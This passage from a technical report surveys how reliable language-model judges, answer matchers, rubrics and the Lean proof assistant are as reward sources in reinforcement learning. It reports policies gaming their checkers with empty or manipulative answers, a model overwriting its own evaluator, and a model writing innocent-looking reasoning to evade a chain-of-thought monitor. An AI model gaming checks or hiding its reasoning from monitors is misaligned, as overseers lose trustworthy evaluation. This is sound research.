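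Human graders make mistakes too, which limits how high a judge's measured accuracy can go. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested GPT-OSS-120B on the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of human-graded proofs. The model matched the human labels 87.7% of the time, while the labelers themselves were an estimated 90.4% accurate.

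They also showed that a judge can score well on this collection without following any mathematics. They wrote a rule that predicts "correct" only if the proof contains a row of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often get geometry wrong, and because the OpenAI models that produced many of the correct proofs separate sections with hyphens. A high score on a collection like this is therefore weak evidence that a judge can follow a proof.

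### Harder proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts checked every step. The language models acting as judges saw the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. In the July 2026 results, the judges differed widely in strictness.

| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
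| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% |

These rates are probably worse than a judge would have on a typical batch of proofs, because the team chose proofs on which a smaller judge gave different verdicts across several runs and dropped the easy ones. The test therefore measures how judges handle plausible proofs, the kind a strong model is likely to write.

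GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of which had only minor issues, such as a conventional omission or an inconsequential choice of notation. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, and 99 of those had a flaw in the reasoning or structure, such as an unjustified leap or an incomplete proof.

A judge can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues required the judge's explanation to match the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's success on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. In August 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 named the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, for 72.3% of 350 olympiad proofs and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones. Repairing a proof or rewarding its good steps requires locating the error as well as reaching the correct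 verdict.

Among these general-purpose models, better provers were better at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). Kong and colleagues compared 11 models on 31 problems that appeared in both their proving and judging tests. The better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs, so proving skill was only weakly related to overall judging performance (correlation 0.21). The result was different for Lean specialists, whose narrow training may have left them unable to act as judges at all.

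Partial credit is harder still. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and produced 48 solutions that deserved different grades. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

where a difference of d points counts as d². Identical grades score 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Two human experts scored 0.76 against each other. In October 2026, none of the 14 models tested reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53.

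When given a reference solution and marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 overgraded by an average of 2.2 points out of 7 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undergraded by 0.7. The experts gave identical grades to only 58% of the solutions, but their grades were within one point of each other on 85%.

### What happens when valid proofs are rare

Mahdavi and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 could judge more than 90% of proofs correctly on ProofBench, another set of graded competition proofs. In a harder test, they had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs written by a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, 24 for each of two difficult problems from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them.

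The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 correct verdicts out of 48 is 85.4%. All 48 proofs were invalid, so GPT-5 was wrong to accept seven of them, and a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 100%.

The false acceptance rate was 7/48, or 14.6%. The next table shows what this rate would mean for batches of 1,000 proofs if the judge accepted 90% of valid proofs. The 90% is my assumption, because the test had no valid proofs.

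| Valid proofs in the batch | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 73 | 86% |
| 100 | 90 | 131 | 41% |
| 10 | 9 | 144 | 6% |

So the same judge could be useful for problems that a model usually solves but nearly useless for those it almost never solves. Searching through many attempts makes this worse. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with this error rate would accept at least one of 24 invalid proofs about 98% of the time, by the selection formula from the previous section.

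The 14.6% estimate is rough, because with 48 proofs the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 27%, and two problems can't represent hard mathematics in general. GPT-5 is also an old model by now. But GPT-5.5 accepted 27% in Kong and colleagues' test, which used a different and deliberately difficult set of proofs, and that result gives no reason to think newer judges have solved the problem.

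### Contradictions are easier to catch than missing premises

A judge can find a contradiction by reading the text, but can notice a missing premise only by working out what the argument needs. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *Critical or Compliant?*, using moral judgments about pictured situations rather than mathematical proofs. They took sound explanations and either removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail, then asked six models that can read images whether each explanation contained an error.

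The models caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. People likewise caught 69% of the contradictions and 39% of the omissions. In a smaller test with five calls for each explanation, the judge caught the contradictions every time but caught only 42% of the omissions in at least one call.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference to omissions and little to contradictions.

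| Prompt | Omissions caught | Sound explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Focus on omissions | 90% | 50% |

Listing the types of error helped the judge catch far more omissions with no more false alarms. With the prompt that focused on omissions, the judge caught a few more but flagged half of the sound explanations. Moral arguments leave more unsaid than proofs do, so these percentages may not carry over to mathematics.

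Some evidence suggests that language-model judges also overlook gaps in logical and mathematical proofs. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution derives a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the rule themselves. In an example from *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests judges on university-level proofs, a graph theory proof left out the assumption that the graph is connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the proof 0.9 out of 1, while GPT-5.2 Pro found the flaw.

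In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required calculation from worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Four small judge models, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, passed 78–99% of the altered solutions. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. But Madiraju asked the models whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present, so a reader who can easily supply the missing calculation may be right to answer yes.

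That ambiguity affects real proofs too, because mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. Which gaps are acceptable depends on the field. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) attributes some of its judge's mistakes to unfamiliar conventions, under which authors assume certain properties of objects without stating them. If gaps are to count as errors, the prompt has to specify how much a proof may leave out.

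### Stricter prompts

The prompt also affects how well a model judges mathematical proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues tested two prompts on a 30-billion-parameter model, using 204 competition proofs, most of them invalid, and taking the majority of five verdicts on each. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every valid proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were valid. A stricter prompt designed for proofs raised precision to 58% but lowered recall to 87%.

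*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes examples of strict prompts, which give the judge specific faults to look for instead of a vague question about quality. Under one prompt, the judge must read from the beginning and stop at the first step that is wrong or makes an unjustified leap. Under another, it must fail any proof that misses a case or applies a theorem without checking that its conditions hold.

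When Mahdavi and colleagues had the judge assess each step separately and accepted a proof only if every step was approved, precision rose but recall and accuracy fell sharply, as expected from the previous section's arithmetic for long chains.

### More computation and voting

Running a judge several times can reduce random mistakes, but the gains are usually modest. Kwok and colleagues raised a judge's accuracy on pairs of coding-agent runs from 74.7% to 77.4% by averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one. Mahdavi and colleagues found that choosing the best of several mathematical proofs improved with up to 32 judgments per proof, but not with more. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor providing a correct solution fixed GPT-5's errors on the USAMO proofs.

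Kong and colleagues tried a stricter rule with a judge they had trained on expert-labeled proofs. They counted a proof as valid only if the judge accepted it in all eight separate passes. On 94 proofs held out from training, this cut the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. Eight independent passes with the same error rates would have accepted almost no invalid proofs, but also only 19% of the valid ones. The passes evidently agreed most of the time, so the stricter rule still accepted most of the valid proofs, but also many of the invalid ones that a single pass would accept.

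Grayzel tested a combination of three models on all 1,000 olympiad proofs. The false acceptance rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81.5% | 81.2% | 10% |
| Majority of three models | 74.4% | 91.2% | 16% |
| All three models must accept | 85.5% | 77.7% | 7% |

A majority vote of the three models accepted more invalid proofs than DeepSeek alone because the other two models were more lenient. Requiring all three to accept a proof suits cases where accepting an invalid proof is worse than rejecting a valid one, but human graders had rejected about one in seven of the proofs that all three accepted.

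## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of checker?

A policy in training, unlike the proof writers in the previous section, keeps shifting its outputs toward whatever earned a reward, so the checker soon has to score outputs unlike those in any fixed test set. It also has to score far more of them. Huang and colleagues tested their checkers on 8,000 labeled answers, but in their training runs the policy wrote 8 answers to each of 1,024 problems at every step, or about 3.7 million answers over 450 steps.

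Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a kind of empty answer that the policy writes once in a million times. A test set of 8,000 answers will almost certainly contain no example. But the empty answer earns full reward whenever it appears, so training makes it a little more likely. If each step multiplies its odds by 1.05 (an invented rate), it will stay below 1% of outputs for about 190 steps, when it is easy to miss, then reach 10% after about 240 steps and 90% after about 330.

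### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Many mistakes do not grow like this. Call the false acceptance rate ρ⁺ and the false rejection rate ρ⁻. If mistakes strike at random, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so this difference drives learning. With ρ⁺ = 10% and ρ⁻ = 14%, J is 0.76, and training moves in the right direction at roughly three quarters of the normal speed. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers.

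Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which left J at 0.2. A 7B Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. An 8B Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

Errors are more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. In another experiment from the survey, Egashira and colleagues built arithmetic checkers that wrongly accepted any response with a certain feature. When the feature was a particular word, final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was a stock opening phrase, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the checker wrongly accepted responses with the feature only half the time, the policy did not exploit the error.

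The last result makes sense, because training favors an exploit only if the checker accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. An exploit that works half the time doesn't help a policy that solves 80% of its problems, but it would greatly increase the reward of one that solves 10%. Training should therefore favor exploits most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

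### Rules, models and a cascade in one setup

Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of checker under the same training conditions. They began with 8,000 answers to mathematics problems from four datasets. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and two people who checked a sample of 1,000 labels rarely disagreed with GPT-4o.

The three rule-based matchers almost never accepted a wrong answer. The simplest, which mostly compares strings, averaged 86% recall, matching the figure given earlier. The other two averaged 92% and 93%.

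The matchers' recall fell to between 78% and 88% on the hardest of the four problem sets, and was lower for answers from stronger models. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more complicated forms. A matcher that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more and more correct answers as the policy improves. On general science questions, the matchers accepted only 35–58% of correct answers.

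To recover those answers, the team built a cascade. The matcher goes first, and a language model looks only at the answers that the matcher rejects. If the two make independent mistakes, the cascade's error rates are

false rejection = ρ⁻(rules) × ρ⁻(model)

false acceptance = ρ⁺(rules) + (1 − ρ⁺(rules)) × ρ⁺(model).

The cascade rejects fewer correct answers than either part alone, but it accepts at least as many wrong ones as the more lenient part. The matcher can't override the model's acceptance, so the cascade accepts any wrong answer that the model accepts.

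The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, using GRPO with no penalty for drifting from the original model. The main runs used mathematics problems from DeepScaleR. Others used Skywork-OR1, also mathematics, and WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science. The table gives the score of each run's best checkpoint on six mathematics benchmarks or, for science, on a set of graduate-level questions.

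| Checker | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the team's fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the off-the-shelf model to the rules raised scores by 2.3 points. General-verifier, a 1.5B model that other researchers had trained to check answers, raised them by about 2 points in mathematics and 3.6 in science. The matcher had been missing more than half of the correct science answers.

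The team then fine-tuned the off-the-shelf model on about 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. Its static scores improved. On answers the matcher had rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

It was worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The table understates the damage because it uses the best checkpoint. The training reward and GPT-4o's assessment diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on science, where even the best checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained model. The policy learned to submit nearly empty answers or long stretches of meaningless text, which the checker accepted.

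### Why did one fine-tuned checker fail and another hold?

Huang and colleagues tested how common these weaknesses were by giving a range of checkers 13 kinds of empty, meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made their own checker more vulnerable. For example, it accepted 35% of answers that began with a misleading preamble, up from 22%.

But the original model also accepted more than 20% of several kinds of bad answer, and the training run against it did not collapse. General-verifier had similar weaknesses, and the run against it did not collapse either. The team suspects that the policy was too weak to find the original model's flaws. Chance may also matter. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, though only the random seed differed. One successful run is therefore weak evidence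 that a checker is safe to train against.

Two versions of xVerify, a model that outputs a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, were the most robust checkers in the probe. They accepted at most 1.1% of the main kinds of bad answer. The team put the larger version into the cascade and trained for 550 steps. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and accuracy kept rising.

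Huang and colleagues recommend direct checkers such as xVerify, arguing that a manipulative answer can steer the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict. Their explanation is plausible, but xVerify also differed in size and training data from the checker that failed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0% of the bad answers on average, while the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size accepted 1.2%.

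Scoring every step does not remove the problem either. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, it lost 43% of its gain in reward, so a large part of the gain had come from wording. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5B policy using a process reward model to score whole responses, the policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%.

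Models can also learn to evade monitors they are trained against. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for passing a monitor of its written reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning before giving an answer that exploited a flaw in the task. An extra reward for tying the reasoning to the answer reduced this behavior.

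### Can a policy exploit a program?

When an answer matcher is too strict, the policy mostly loses useful training signal. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5 by correcting a matcher's false rejections. Policies can also adapt to a strict matcher. One in Egashira's experiments began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English, though its answers still had to be right.

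Programmatic checkers that accept wrong answers are a greater concern, although the harm varies. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks with incomplete unit tests. The gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out tests barely changed. False acceptances did not increase over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps.

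Helff and colleagues trained models to infer a general rule from examples, but the program checked only whether the output gave each example the right label. The models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and the measured and true rewards diverged after about 250 steps. The program ran its check correctly, but its specification left out the requirement for a general rule. A version of the checker that closed this loophole kept the two rewards together.

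The policy must also be unable to tamper with a programmatic checker. When Wu and colleagues gave a small model the ability to overwrite its own evaluator, it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Even proof checkers have exploitable weaknesses, which the next section covers.

### Selection without training

Searching through many candidates can expose a checker's errors even if the policy never changes. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) showed this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. For each of 60 tasks, they hid a program made of four arithmetic operations, sampled N candidate programs, and kept the one a checker scored highest.

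One checker ran each candidate program on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs to get the program's true score. The other, a learned formula, estimated that score from the program's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighboring operations appeared. The researchers then divided the true score of the formula's pick by that of the first checker's pick. They call this ratio soundness, but it measures relative performance, not whether a checker ever accepts a violation.

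| Candidates | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Most of the fall from 1.00 to 0.13 comes from the program checker's success, since the true score of its picks rose from 0.08 to 0.83. The formula's picks also started at 0.08 and improved until about 512 candidates. Searching further lowered their score to 0.10, which is still slightly better than picking at random.

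This is weak evidence about real judges, because the formula added up surface features and couldn't work out what a program computes, so it was bound to have large blind spots. In a bigger version of the experiment, with about 10 billion possible programs, the quality of a similar formula's picks leveled off instead of getting worse. A stronger learned checker's picks kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, though its ratio still fell to 0.59.

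Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models that judged real Python code without running it. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on one set of problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop that could be due to chance.

Their mathematics helps explain when more search does harm. Put both scores on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If true scores and checker scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, then

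expected true score of the pick = ρ × expected highest checker score among N candidates.

With ρ = 0.5, the search gains half as much as it would with a perfect checker, but adding candidates never makes the result worse. More candidates can make the result worse only if the checker overrates particular kinds of candidate, so that a longer search finds more of them.

### A stronger judge cannot repair an incomplete rubric

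Open-ended tasks may have no reference answer, so developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language-model judge marks as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models not used in training then assessed the same responses.

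Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits rejected by panel, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by panel, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

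The weaker judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria before the medical run, but by the end of the run, about two thirds of the criteria it newly marked as satisfied were not actually met. On an outside medical benchmark, the policy trained under the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained under the stronger judge kept improving.

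The most common mistake, accounting for 33% of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, was to credit a criterion that required both A and B when the response supplied only one. A judge that makes this mistake on a chain of conditions would pass it even if one condition was not met. The stronger judge made about one seventh as many mistakes overall, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

The rubric was still a problem with the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the responses of the medical model trained with that judge on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. Training had made the responses more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

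The likely cause is a specification gap. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each setup only once. The panel members may also share a preference for shorter answers, but the loss of factual accuracy is harder to attribute to preference.

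### Training a proof writer against a learned checker

The strongest counterexample to the failures above comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, who trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language with a learned checker as the source of reward. They first had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. They then trained the checker to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with a reward of

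1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

The checker could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. So the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the checker's analyses, as scored by the same meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the checker's proof scores.

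The proof writer also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the checker's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which had to match the checker's score and give real reasons. If the format was right and the reasons were good, the rewards were as follows:

| Checker's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
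| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A writer with a flawed proof therefore does better by admitting the flaw than by denying it, and best by fixing it first.

As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to check, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the checker on them. For each new proof, they generated many analyses and had the meta-verifier examine any reported faults. A proof received the low score if enough analyses agreed on a confirmed fault, and a 1 if no analysis found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. The last two rounds used no human labels.

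Mathematicians graded the final results. The model used a large search in which a finished proof had to pass all 64 checks. It solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

This is good evidence that training against a learned proof checker can produce valid proofs. It is weaker evidence about which safeguard was responsible, because the paper doesn't compare this run with one that used a fixed checker or one without the meta-verifier. The experts also graded only the highest-scoring proofs, so their grades don't measure the checker's false acceptance rate during training.

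### Where a general model beats the rules

Answer matchers do worst when answers are complicated, such as matrices, sets or piecewise functions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 disagreed with math-verify, the matcher Huang's team used in its training runs. o3 was right in 94% of them, according to human labels. This suggests that o3 is more reliable when the two conflict on such answers, but 94% is not its overall accuracy because the sample contained only disagreements.

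Aggarwal and colleagues then trained four small models on Principia, their collection of such problems, with GPT-OSS-120B checking the answers. The models' average scores rose by 7–18% on a new benchmark graded by o3. They also improved on competition problems with numerical answers, where a lenient judge would do little to raise scores.

Higher scores alone do not prove that a checker worked. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why this happened. The effect was small or absent in other model families, but 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

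In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues trained a model from a different model family, Cohere's Command R7B, to follow instructions. A language model judged each response against a checklist to produce the reward, and a separate program tested the trained model. The test score rose from 73.9% to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, compared with 88.9% when the program itself supplied the rewards. The score essentially did not improve when the judge was a fixed copy of the model from before training.

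The choice of checklist affected scores as much as the choice of judge. With the same 20B judge, scores after 200 steps were 75.1% with checklists written by the starting model, 82.4% with ones from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true requirements.

Dash and colleagues also had the policy grade itself. It could then earn more reward by approving more of its own work, and in the simplest version its score fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. To stabilize the grading, they trained the model on examples with known labels and on selected recent responses, took several votes on each requirement, and penalized overly generous grading. The best run reached 77.0% at step 100, only 3 points above its starting score. This doesn't show that the method would hold up over the 400 steps in which the simplest version declined.

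### What separates the runs that held from those that failed?

A checker's accuracy before training matters less than whether it has an error that the policy can find and repeat for more reward than it would get by doing the task properly. GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini and held up better in training, but Huang's fine-tuned checker was more accurate than the original and still failed when a model was trained against it. A capable judge has fewer such errors, and xVerify's resistance to meaningless answers probably protected its run for the same reason.

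Continuing to correct the checker on the policy's current outputs also helps. Reddy M and Karmakar trained one policy against a fixed reward model and another against the same model refitted with results from running a tenth of the code. With the fixed model, the reward from running the code fell by 90%, while with the refitted one it ended six times as high. Refitting on a language-model judge's labels with the same budget worked less well. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the policy's own answers beat both one trained on other answers and the larger GPT-OSS-120B used without training.

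A corrected judge can still be exploited in other ways, however. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on the exploits they had found, and Gupta and Joshi report that this prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search then found other inputs that the fine-tuned judge wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time.

Some training runs may have shown no reward hacking only because they ended early. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to study this by planting known biases in a judge and watching for when hacking begins. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478, so a 100-step test would have missed most of that range.

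The training reward usually rises as hacking spreads, so developers cannot rely on it to reveal the problem. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint, long after the panel's scores did. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measured how much the policy's responses changed when it could see the rubric. Under the weaker judge, this difference stopped shrinking around when real improvement did, within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run.

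## What does a formal check guarantee, and what does it miss?

A proof assistant comes closer than any other checker to having no errors that a policy can exploit. In 2026, mathematicians relied on one to confirm AI-written proofs of more than ten million lines, too long for anyone to check by reading. That same year, researchers reported that a model in training had learned to pass a proof assistant's checks without proving the theorems. Both are possible because a proof assistant gives a very strong guarantee, but only about a narrow claim.

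### How Lean reaches a verdict

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an expression of the type "integer". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, a proof that the square of every even number is even takes a number n, a number k and a proof that n = 2k. It returns the number 2k² and a proof that n² = 2 × 2k².

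Checking a theorem takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language, using definitions from a library. Most projects use Mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.
2. A person or a model writes the proof, usually as a script of tactics, which are commands that build part of a proof or search for it.
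3. A large program, the elaborator, runs the script and produces a proof term, the full expression with every step spelled out.
4. The kernel, a much smaller program, works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If they match, Lean accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

The elaborator has bugs, but they shouldn't affect the verdict, because the kernel checks whatever the elaborator produces.

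The kernel also checks how the steps fit together, using the same type check it applies to each step. To use a lemma, a proof must supply evidence for each of the lemma's hypotheses, and the kernel compares the type of that evidence with the type the lemma requires. For example, a proof can't apply a lemma about positive numbers to a number that might be zero.

Every proof rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, and Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows picking an element from any nonempty collection. The third allows treating equivalent objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. An unfinished proof contains the placeholder "sorry", which Lean counts as an extra axiom and includes in the list for every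 theorem that depends on it.

### What acceptance establishes

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms under Lean's rules, provided the trusted base is right. The trusted base includes:

- Lean's logic and the permitted axioms, which must not lead to a contradiction
- the kernel, which must apply the rules correctly
- the compiler, the supporting software and the hardware that run the kernel
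- the software that hands the proof to the kernel and reports the result.

We have good reason to trust Lean's logic. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's. The paper also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore probably be a problem for most of mathematics.

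Programming mistakes in the kernel are a more realistic worry. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, that the kernel had skipped a check on part of one kind of definition. This made it possible to prove False, the statement that is never true. Everything follows from False, so a kernel with this bug could accept a proof of anything. The developers had a fix an hour after the bug report.

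The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language. Kumar's week-old copy of nanoda had a separate bug that its developers had already fixed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

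That objection soon weakened when an AI system at OpenAI found more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel and de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of them. The Collatz proof had also needed two different bugs at once. But independent checkers help only if their mistakes differ. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's Collatz bug because its developer had ported that part of the code.

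The Lean developers have since added kernels that come with correctness proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Its proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, as long as the set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but not in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. A version in Rust, con-ron, uses a different compiler, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

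This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in the official kernel would undermine con-leche only if the proof happened to depend on that bug.

### The Fermat proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a human effort to formalize the proof, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the theorem was the last entry left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges.

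If a judge accepted 99.99% of valid theorems and its mistakes were independent, it would have only about a 5% chance of accepting all 29,511.

The proof's length doesn't make it harder to tell what it establishes. If Claude had written a false intermediate theorem or chosen a bad definition in the middle of the argument, it would have wasted time, but the final theorem would still have been correct. A human reviewer needs to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which for Fermat's theorem are little more than whole numbers and powers.

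Anthropic reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that a program called comparator confirmed its final statement matches Mathlib's. Another program, Nanoda, also checked the proof. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, so he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Riemann proof

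The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about the zeta function, whose zeros carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed. In Mathlib's version, for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

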